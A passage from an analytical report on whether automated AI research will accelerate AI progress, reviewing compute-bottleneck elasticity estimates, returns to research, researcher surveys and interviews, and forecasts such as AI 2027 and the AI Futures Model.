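Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, or how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning or interpretation. When σ is 0, extra code can't make up for any of that lack, and the cap is the same as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from a model of AI's effect on the whole economy, and says no estimate for AI research exists. Demirer and colleagues use 0.25 in their model of how code turns into releases.

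The next table assumes that coding took 40% of researchers' time and becomes instant and free. It applies the first formula to the resulting labour, with compute fixed and a set to 0.5.

| σ between coding and other research tasks | Highest possible labour | Effort if ρ = 0 | Effort if ρ = −0.2 | Effort if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
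| 0.61 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Research effort doesn't quite double in any of these cases. It would double if coding had taken a somewhat larger share of the time and if both σ were 0.61 and ρ were close to 0. For automated coding, σ matters more than ρ, although nearly all of the debate has been about ρ.

The two may also be linked. A researcher who isn't sure which of 50 settings to use can have an agent write a program that tries them all. This replaces judgement with code and raises σ, but the program needs chips for 50 runs instead of one.

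## Estimates of the compute limit from laboratory data

The elasticities in these models come from manufacturing, the wider economy or personal judgement. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, gives the first estimate for AI laboratories. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They count 27 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year), but the periods they list add up to 25.

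### How prices reveal the elasticity

Because the elasticity of substitution describes how a laboratory's mix of compute and staff responds to their relative prices, a history of prices and purchases can reveal it. The first equation that Whitfill and Wu fit is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage, r is the price of computation and σ is the elasticity. Suppose wages rise sixfold relative to the price of computation. The elasticity is 0.5 if compute per employee then rises about 2.4-fold, and about 2.6 if it rises 100-fold.

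Whitfill and Wu priced computation at cloud rental rates, adjusted for how much each chip can calculate. They took headcounts, which include all staff, from PitchBook, a business database. They got average wages from financial statements for DeepMind in most years and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and estimated the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They added up the compute each company had used to train the models it released in a given year, then assumed that research used one-third as much.

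### Opposite results from the same history

This first version gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

In the second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, whose size grows in proportion to the final training run. If the final run uses ten times as much compute as last year's, so does each useful experiment. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

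| Version of the estimate | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to predict laboratory wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The same shift in spending has a different interpretation in each version. Laboratories devoted a growing share of their budgets to computation as it became much cheaper relative to wages, so computation is probably a good substitute for other inputs. But final training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Since laboratories spent a larger share of their budgets on computation despite this rise, they probably can't do without such experiments.

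Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 in the table is below 1, which means labour and compute are not good substitutes. The result with raw compute therefore depends on how the price of computation is measured. If that price fell further than rental rates suggest, the same rise in compute per employee was a weaker response, because the price change behind it was larger.

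What agents can achieve depends heavily on whether the elasticity is 2.58 or zero. If compute is fixed, and labour and compute matter equally at today's mix, the constant-elasticity formula implies that ten times as much labour raises research effort 4.6-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, 3.2-fold at 1, and not at all at zero. Instant coding that raises researchers' output by a factor of 1.67 would increase research effort by 32% at an elasticity of 2.58. At zero it would not increase research effort, and agents would help only by freeing compute.

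Whitfill and Wu derive a similar threshold for AI that does all the research. If the elasticity is above 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips can accelerate without limit, provided the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. If it is below 1, this can happen only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off such acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

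The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. The second interval barely includes the manufacturing estimate of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett used.

### A number of experiments that never changes

The second result has a more serious problem than sampling error. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant that reflects how much smaller than the final training run a useful experiment can be. Under their assumption, this number is the same for OpenAI in 2016 and in 2024.

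Substituting the assumption into their equation shows what is left to estimate. With T for training compute, the second version is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

Replacing K with T/3 and rearranging gives

ln H = constant + σ ln T − σ ln(w/r)

The equation no longer includes research compute and now relates a company's headcount to its training compute and to relative prices. The second version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, which is unsurprising because training compute appears on both sides of the original equation.

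In the rearranged equation, an elasticity of −0.10 would also imply that staff numbers fall slightly as experiments become more expensive, but laboratories hired rapidly while their training runs grew. Whitfill and Wu avoid this contradiction only because they estimate σ from the price term alone and let the term for training compute vary freely.

If the equation has to hold as a whole, the elasticity depends on how the number of experiments changed. Suppose a near-frontier experiment becomes four times as expensive relative to wages while staff numbers double. The elasticity is 0.5 if the number of experiments stays the same, zero if it also doubles, and 1 if it halves. Nobody outside the laboratories knows which case is closest to what happened.

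Whitfill and Wu's assumption that experiments use one-third as much compute as training also conflicts with a later estimate by Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Experiments and other research would then have used about nine times as much compute as final runs, a ratio 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. They took their ratio from a report on OpenAI's budget, in which "training" seems to have included a lot of experimental work, and applied it to the compute used to train released models.

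A 27-fold error would be harmless if it were the same everywhere, because it would change only the constant. Permanent differences between companies are also harmless, since the regression gives each company its own constant. But a ratio that rose or fell over the years would bias the result, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

They still give one argument for the second version. If the first were correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed the estimate, but it did. This would be a good test if they had measured training and research compute separately, but in their data one is always three times the other. Adding training compute therefore means trying to explain compute per employee partly with compute itself, which can change the estimate even if the first version is correct.

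The study therefore gives little reason to prefer either number. Whitfill and Wu call the findings inconclusive in their paper with Cunningham and colleagues.

### Whether experiments must grow with the models

Even with better accounts of past spending, researchers could not tell which version is right without knowing whether useful experiments have to grow as fast as the final training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed because nobody knows the answer. They read the limited data as ruling out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments do have to keep pace.

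Some methods bring most of their benefit at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They removed improvements from a modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the individual improvements had less than doubled its efficiency, and the gains varied little with model size.

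The switch from the LSTM to the transformer was different because the transformer's advantage grew with the training budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. Extrapolating to 2023, they can account for a total 3,360-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, while everything else they included contributes a factor of only about 2.6.

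Multiplying the separate gains from the small changes and the switch to the transformer predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM in the small tests, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. A laboratory that adds up the savings its agents report from hundreds of separate tests could overestimate its progress in the same way.

The figures for 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, while the extrapolation goes up to 10^23, more than a million times as many. Epoch AI's newsletter essay also gives the study's total gain as more than 20,000-fold, about six times the figure in the revised paper. The experiments leave out improvements in post-training (the training that follows the initial stage), and the total excludes gains from better data. According to Epoch AI, models had recently improved without much growth in training compute,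 which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale.

Even if the extrapolation is right, laboratories may not need to test at large scale. The transformer beat the LSTM in the small tests, so a laboratory with few chips would have chosen the transformer but underestimated the gain. It might have predicted the larger gain, as Gundlach and colleagues did, by testing several small sizes and extending the trend. Large tests are essential only when a laboratory would choose the wrong method or infer the wrong trend from small ones.

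Small experiments can give misleading results for larger models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small runs to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between larger models and more training data. They recommended too little data, a mistake DeepMind corrected in 2022 in its study of a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the 2020 recommendation wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan had tested and more as models grew, although for much of the range in use today, the compute used was still less than ten times what was needed.

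Chan and colleagues cite the same two studies, from 2020 and 2022, as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs. This is partly right, because small size was only one cause of Kaplan's error. The others were leaving some of the model's parameters out of the count and using a fixed warm-up period at the start of training, and more careful small experiments could have avoided both. But only later work showed that the first extrapolation was wrong. Epoch AI also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

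*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives the most direct evidence on how much compute discoveries have needed. Barnett estimated the compute needed to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. But half of the 36 would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or if each project had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2.

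If the compute needed for a demanding innovation doubles every year, it would rise 32-fold over five years, while the compute for a final training run, which grows four- to fivefold a year, would rise at least 1,000-fold. The truth would then lie between the two versions that Whitfill and Wu tested, in which the size of useful experiments either doesn't depend on the size of the final run or grows in proportion to it.

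Barnett's figures may understate the importance of compute because they count every innovation equally. If two changes account for 88% of the progress, it matters little that a laboratory could have made half of the others on eight chips. The figures could also overstate its importance, since researchers with plenty of compute may have used more than they needed. The results cover only publicly known pre-training methods.

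Compute for the final training run can limit progress even if discovering a method takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which better algorithms stop helping until training runs are large enough to benefit from them. But they also suggest that laboratories found methods suited to large scale because their compute was growing. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academics do now. We can't tell from the historical record how well that search would go, because the leading laboratories' compute has never stopped growing.

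### Returns to research effort

Estimates of how much progress additional research brings have a similar weakness. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated the returns to research, r, from publications and past progress in three fields. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (one runs from 0.38 to 2.71), and only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above the threshold of 1.

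Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and r stayed at these levels. They start from a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. It also uses an average value from Ho and Whitfill that implies doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe if researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

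Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of a laboratory's research spending goes to compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and the supply of compute is fixed, growth in AI labour yields only a third of the full return. Estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that omit compute then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. The reduction would be smaller if better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

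The estimate for language models also assumes that efficiency triples every year. If it instead grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now thinks most likely, r roughly doubles, from 0.6 to 1.3. Plausible changes to the inputs can therefore move r above or below 1. Chan and colleagues also warn that past values of r may be too high because fast-growing compute probably made some of the software improvements possible.

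Ho and Whitfill conclude that new experiments would be more useful than further analysis of the same records. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Other experiments would measure how much progress comes from better data and how well methods that succeed in small runs work in large ones. Measuring the latter at frontier scale would take a training run that few organisations can afford.

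Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute, possibly using AI agents instead of people to save money. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A trial that only doubled labour could rule out an elasticity of zero but could hardly distinguish between higher values, because the elasticity makes little difference at that scale. Giving some teams ten times as many agents with the same experimental compute would be much more informative than adding a few colleagues.

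### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues also try to assess the feedback from better AI to faster research without first settling the elasticity of substitution. They ask how much an improvement in today's models helps to improve the next ones. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effort gained per point × points gained from efficiency > 1

The points are on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first factor is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They measure growth in research effort as the spending-weighted average of growth in staff, experimental compute and inference compute.

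The third factor is set at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. This figure comes from how scores rise with training compute, and applying it to efficiency assumes that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute. Results from Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption, because they suggest that the gain from a better algorithm depends on how much compute a laboratory has.

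With those two values, the condition holds if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and assume there was no uplift when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. Since 9% is below 15%, they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, though the gain per point seems to be rising.

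That conclusion is sensitive to two uncertain inputs. The second row and last column of the table come from putting other values into the paper's formula and leaving everything else unchanged, so those results are not in the paper itself.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per point | Gain per point if uplift is fourfold | Gain per point if uplift is twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 15% | 9% | 4% |
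| 10 times a year | 7% | 9% | 4% |

Acceleration is already self-sustaining if efficiency grows tenfold a year and the fourfold uplift is real. If the uplift is only twofold, the gain per point is too small to sustain acceleration at either growth rate.

Research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, especially since laboratories began using many more coding agents. If effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency grew tenfold, the threshold would be about 11%, and even a fourfold uplift would not reach it.

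The estimate of 9% per point is probably too high as an average. Staff tend to overestimate their gains. Even a true fourfold gain would only double research effort if compute were fixed, labour and compute were equally important, and the elasticity of substitution between them were 1. The gain would then be 4% per point. The fourfold figure also comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

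But the average gain per point can understate the recent gain. If the first eight points brought no benefit and the last eight brought the whole fourfold uplift, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. Coding agents may well have followed this pattern, because an agent that often fails can waste as much time as it saves, while a slightly better one can take over the whole task.

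Another method in the paper suggests a lower value. Cunningham and colleagues cite research implying that a model one point better is worth about 15% to 30% more AI workers. Multiplying that figure by the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI workers gives the increase in total research effort. For that increase to reach the 15% threshold, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its R&D budget on AI workers at the upper end of the range, and more than the whole budget at the lower end. The lower threshold of 7% would require between about a quarter and a half of the budget. OpenAI's published figures suggest that its researchers' agents used at least about 1% of its compute, but they don't rule out a much larger share. The research behind the 15% to 30% range dates from 2023, before coding agents, so it may underestimate the value of better models.

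### Acceleration that needs outside help

AI can make a laboratory's research much faster without reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

At their central values, if each point on the index raises research effort by 9%, a one-point improvement eventually leads to about 0.56 of a further point. That leads to another 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, until the total, including the original point, approaches 2.3 points. The gains shrink because these values are below the threshold. Above it, each gain would be larger than the one before.

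In the same model, a single rise in productivity has a limited effect. If agents double research effort once, and effort and efficiency then both go back to tripling every year, progress speeds up at first but returns to its old rate because the laboratory has used up the easier ideas sooner. Without further feedback, the laboratory ends up with twice the efficiency it would otherwise have had, a lead of about seven and a half months. Efficiency would keep improving at twice the old pace only if research effort grew ninefold every year instead of threefold.

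Acceleration can also fade because agents improve only some parts of AI development, and the remaining parts limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason, with the largest gains in work that is easy to check. Progress then slows until agents can improve the other parts too.

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. This could be a temporary spurt, the result of steady growth in outside inputs, or the start of a self-sustaining process.

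## What researchers and forecasters say limits progress

The records that could separate these explanations are mostly inside the laboratories, so outsiders also rely on what researchers and forecasters believe. People who run experiments know whether they spend the day fixing code or waiting for chips, but they find it much harder to say how the day would have gone without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

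### Value and speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported that AI tools made their work 3 times as fast. When asked in three different ways how much the tools multiplied the value of their work, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2.

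METR gives an example in which speed uplift and value uplift differ widely. An academic spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks, so her speed uplift is 3.9. But if the website adds little to her research, her value uplift is close to 1.

METR considers value the better guide to progress in AI R&D, although it is harder to estimate. It asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would have had to hire. METR expected higher answers to the second question because people who work in parallel lose time coordinating, but it found no clear difference. Respondents may have given a general impression instead of working through each question.

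The median respondent recalled a value uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027, in answer to identically worded questions. By these estimates, AI raised the value of respondents' work by about half in the first year and would raise it by only another quarter in the second. Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains by autumn 2026.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People who are enthusiastic about AI tools, or have thought a lot about them, were probably more willing to finish a long survey. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

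METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of their gains from AI of any group. They may have lowered their answers, perhaps too far, because they knew how much developers had overestimated their speed in the 2025 trial. Their work may also differ from other people's, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff's corrections made their estimates more accurate, which would mean that most other respondents' estimates are too high. It recommends that AI companies also ask managers or productivity researchers about the gains, as their judgments may be less personal.

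### What researchers say holds them up

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. All eight described coding and debugging as important and slow, and one had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single component. Six also stressed planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this took much less time. All eight expected engineering to be the main thing AI would automate over the next five years.

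The researchers disagreed about how quickly automation would advance. Two expected that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of the researchers' work. At the other extreme, one called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% a very optimistic upper limit. The two optimists look right so far, because agents ran hundreds of experiments on their own in 2026 tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

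Another participant worried that when an agent reports that a new method has failed, researchers may not be able to tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. They then have to repeat the experiment or risk abandoning a good idea, so an unreliable agent can waste compute even if it writes code quickly.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments. They guessed progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

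The five researchers also distinguished between small and large experiments. Small experiments are often limited mainly by coding time, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But one researcher pointed out that some methods work only on large models. Training on human feedback, for example, might not have improved GPT-2, although it worked on GPT-3.

The two sets of interviews seem to disagree about whether engineering or compute is the main limit because they covered different situations. Owen's participants described how they spent their time in 2024, while Forethought's imagined a company with almost unlimited labour. Both answers fit Amdahl's law, under which engineering can take up most of a researcher's time today but do little to limit progress once agents do it.

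Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier laboratories and four had done so before. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in 5. Some interviewees thought laboratories could solve a shortage of compute by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

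Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought AI would produce ideas easily but have difficulty telling good ones from bad. A scientist at a frontier lab called human time a key constraint, and expected that constraint to disappear once models could judge their own answers well enough.

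| Interviews | Engineering | Compute | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, 8 people, 2024 | All 8 call it slow and expect AI to automate it first | Mentioned as a possible obstacle to running agents | 6 stress planning and hypotheses |
| Forethought, 5 people, March 2024 | Limits small experiments | Most name the running time of experiments as the main limit | Split on how much better choices of experiment would help |
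| Field and colleagues, 25 people, 2025 | 17 expect AI to progress from coding to research | 11 mention it as a possible limit | 15 separate ideas from execution |

These counts may understate how many interviewees considered compute important, because some may have taken its importance for granted and not mentioned it. The interviews also took place before laboratories' use of agents rose steeply in 2026. If agents now do most of the engineering, the same people might complain more about compute and less about debugging.

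Field and colleagues asked whether laboratories would sell models that could speed up AI research. In ten interviews, participants said limited compute was a reason to keep such models for internal use. One former laboratory scientist suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. A laboratory that agreed could move chips from serving customers to research. This would ease a shortage of experimental compute, but the laboratory would lose revenue it needs to buy more chips.

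### How much more compute or better taste would help

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, reports informal polls on how changes in compute would affect researchers' speed. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times the compute would make a researcher's progress between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate of 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute, and said they would work at 0.6 times their usual pace with a tenth of their current compute.

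A cut in compute would hurt these six people more than an increase would help them. The constant-elasticity formula gives the same pattern when ρ is negative. But six answers are far too few to estimate ρ, and safety research often needs less compute than developing frontier models. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that frontier researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 0.4 times their usual pace.

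They also asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go at a company if everyone were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster. Better selection of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25, more than the Twitter respondents expected from ten times the compute. The comparison is rough because the polls reached different people, but it is consistent with the very high pay that Meta offered a few researchers.

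### Competing pictures of automation

Participants in the July 2025 workshop described by Toner and colleagues disagreed about both the size of these effects and how progress would unfold. Some expected AI to take over a growing share of research, with a productivity gain that might start at 20% and rise to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In this scenario, faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks. In a variant, AI also takes over a growing share of research, but the resulting research isn't productive enough for the gains to compound, and AI capabilities level off early.

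Others thought that Amdahl's law would apply, so tasks that automation doesn't speed up, such as devising new research programmes or operating data centres, would limit the overall pace. People also remain central in the "expanding pie" view, but research could still become very fast.

Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away evidence against their view. If a model writes excellent code but has trouble using a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects a plateau sees a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects rapid progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer and assumes that better software will soon fix it.

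The two sides also interpret successes differently. If AI automates more research tasks every year, one side expects the remaining tasks to follow even sooner. The other side replies that the automated tasks were the ones that are easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Both sides could accept METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled and still disagree about what comes next, because an obstacle that hasn't appeared may not exist or may not have slowed progress yet.

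Participants suggested some measurements that would be harder to dismiss. One is how long AI takes to progress from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to setting the direction of research. Another is how much compute a laboratory gives to experiments designed mainly by AI compared with those designed mainly by people. If managers short of chips gave most of them to AI-designed experiments and progress stayed fast, it would be hard to argue that human taste was still the limit.

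### A multiplier for automated coding

In their forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland define a "superhuman coder" as a system that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best programmer, with the company able to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers using 5% of its compute. They assume that this would make coding as a whole about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only five times faster, because people would still choose the experiments and the experiments would still take time to run.

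| Source of the change | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs, idle chips and hopeless runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Designing experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by copies of the same system | 0.8 to 1 |

Together these factors give 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 and called it "just a guess".

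Concentrating compute contributes the most. A team that writes code slowly can't make full use of a laboratory's chips, so laboratories divide them among several projects. With instant coding, a team that used to have a fifth of the chips could use all of them and go about five times faster. The other four teams would then have none, so the laboratory would gain nothing if all five projects were equally valuable. For the laboratory to gain a factor of 3 overall, the chosen project would have to be worth six times as much as each of the others, and someone would need the taste to recognise it in advance.

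Leaving out this factor reduces the estimate from 5.8 to about 2.7. The estimated gain from reducing waste may also be too high. In Kyutai's records, eliminating all failed runs and debugging would have freed enough compute for only about 16% more work, so a doubling would have to come mostly from stopping experiments early and using chips more efficiently.

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to growth in training compute. If compute kept growing at the same rate, a multiplier of 5 would make overall progress about three times as fast, and a multiplier of 2.7 would make it slightly less than twice as fast.

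Kokotajlo and Lifland's own results give another reason for caution. They used the same method for a "superhuman researcher", which also has the taste of the best human researchers, and got a speed-up of 417, the figure that Davidson and Houlden quote. They thought this was too high and chose 25 instead, relying mainly on surveys, including the answers of Forethought's five interviewees. Multiplying separate guesses can easily count the same benefit twice, and the interviewees' answers were also inconsistent. Their direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5, but their estimates for individual improvements multiplied to about 14.

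### Later revisions

In April 2025, the simpler of two models in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) put Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder at 2027. An update in May moved it to 2029. In December, AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a revision called *AI Futures Model* (2025), which gives December 2031 when run with his median assumptions.

About two years of the change in the forecast since April came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model did not account for improvements becoming harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the gains from early tools. Another year came from adding experimental compute to the model, which previously had labour as the only input to software progress.

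The revised model separates coding from research taste. Automated coding lets a lab run experiments faster, but how much this helps depends on how short the lab is of experimental compute, and further coding improvements help less and less. Very fast progress usually requires AI's research taste to improve quickly enough that each doubling of the speed-up takes less time than the one before, even without more compute or better coding. This happens in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

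These assumptions are judgements too, and some may already be out of date. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress on benchmarks would more likely than not slow in the next year or two. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests the opposite for 2026. The critical essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists the original forecast's multipliers for earlier stages as 1.03 to 1.3 for the tools of the time and 1.05 to 1.6 for systems that reach the top scores on RE-Bench. If METR is right that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.8 times as fast, the gains before full automation of coding may be larger than the forecasters expected, even if the fivefold estimate for full automation is too high.

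### A threefold acceleration by 2029

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions, how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%.

The forecasters had to predict whether effective compute would grow three times as fast, expanding as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. It measures how much more compute developers would have needed to match a new model using the older model's algorithms.

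If effective compute had grown 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, it would have risen about 3-million-fold in those six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow 1,728-fold a year. If training compute still grew fourfold a year, algorithms would have to become 432 times as efficient each year instead of 3 times. The two-year period would also have to begin by January 2027.

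METR estimates that Anthropic's current pace of progress is double that of March 2024 to October 2025. But the AI Futures Project says several benchmark trends were already steeper after 2024 than before, so a doubling of the more recent rate could be closer to a tripling of the 2018–2024 rate than it appears.

Both groups thought a much faster build-up of physical compute was unlikely and post-training was the most likely source of acceleration. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median forecast would rise to 18%, while the experts' would hardly change, at 20.5%. High scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected such scores by 2027. This suggests forecasters see little connection between passing engineering tests and a threefold acceleration.

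With so few participants, the medians could easily shift, and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. The difference between the groups is not unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* finds that experts and superforecasters often make similar forecasts, but that experts tend to predict more progress when the two groups disagree.

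### Laboratory staff and outside economists

Field and colleagues found that most of the frontier laboratory researchers they interviewed saw a fairly clear path to automating their work through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Laboratory staff said they had seen one predicted limit after another disappear. Sceptics said that laboratories attract believers and have a financial reason to exaggerate. Academics said their own culture rewards criticism. Each group may know something the other doesn't, but both face pressures that could bias their answers.

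In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In the policy think tank report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) take the letter to imply that the companies are close to fully automating AI R&D. They find some evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but much less evidence about how much automation will speed up AI progress. They note that, as of August, Anthropic's benchmarking showed a recent acceleration but Epoch AI's did not.

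Economists concentrate on that second step. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation need not lead to self-sustaining acceleration. The signatories could therefore be right about automation even if, as the economists say, progress isn't yet accelerating by itself.

The two groups also overlap. The paper by Chan and colleagues has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities, and one of them, the economist Anton Korinek, lists affiliations with both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. The economists also rely on figures from laboratory staff, since Cunningham and colleagues start from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported. The median value uplift in METR's survey was at most half as large, and starting from that figure would put self-sustaining acceleration further away.
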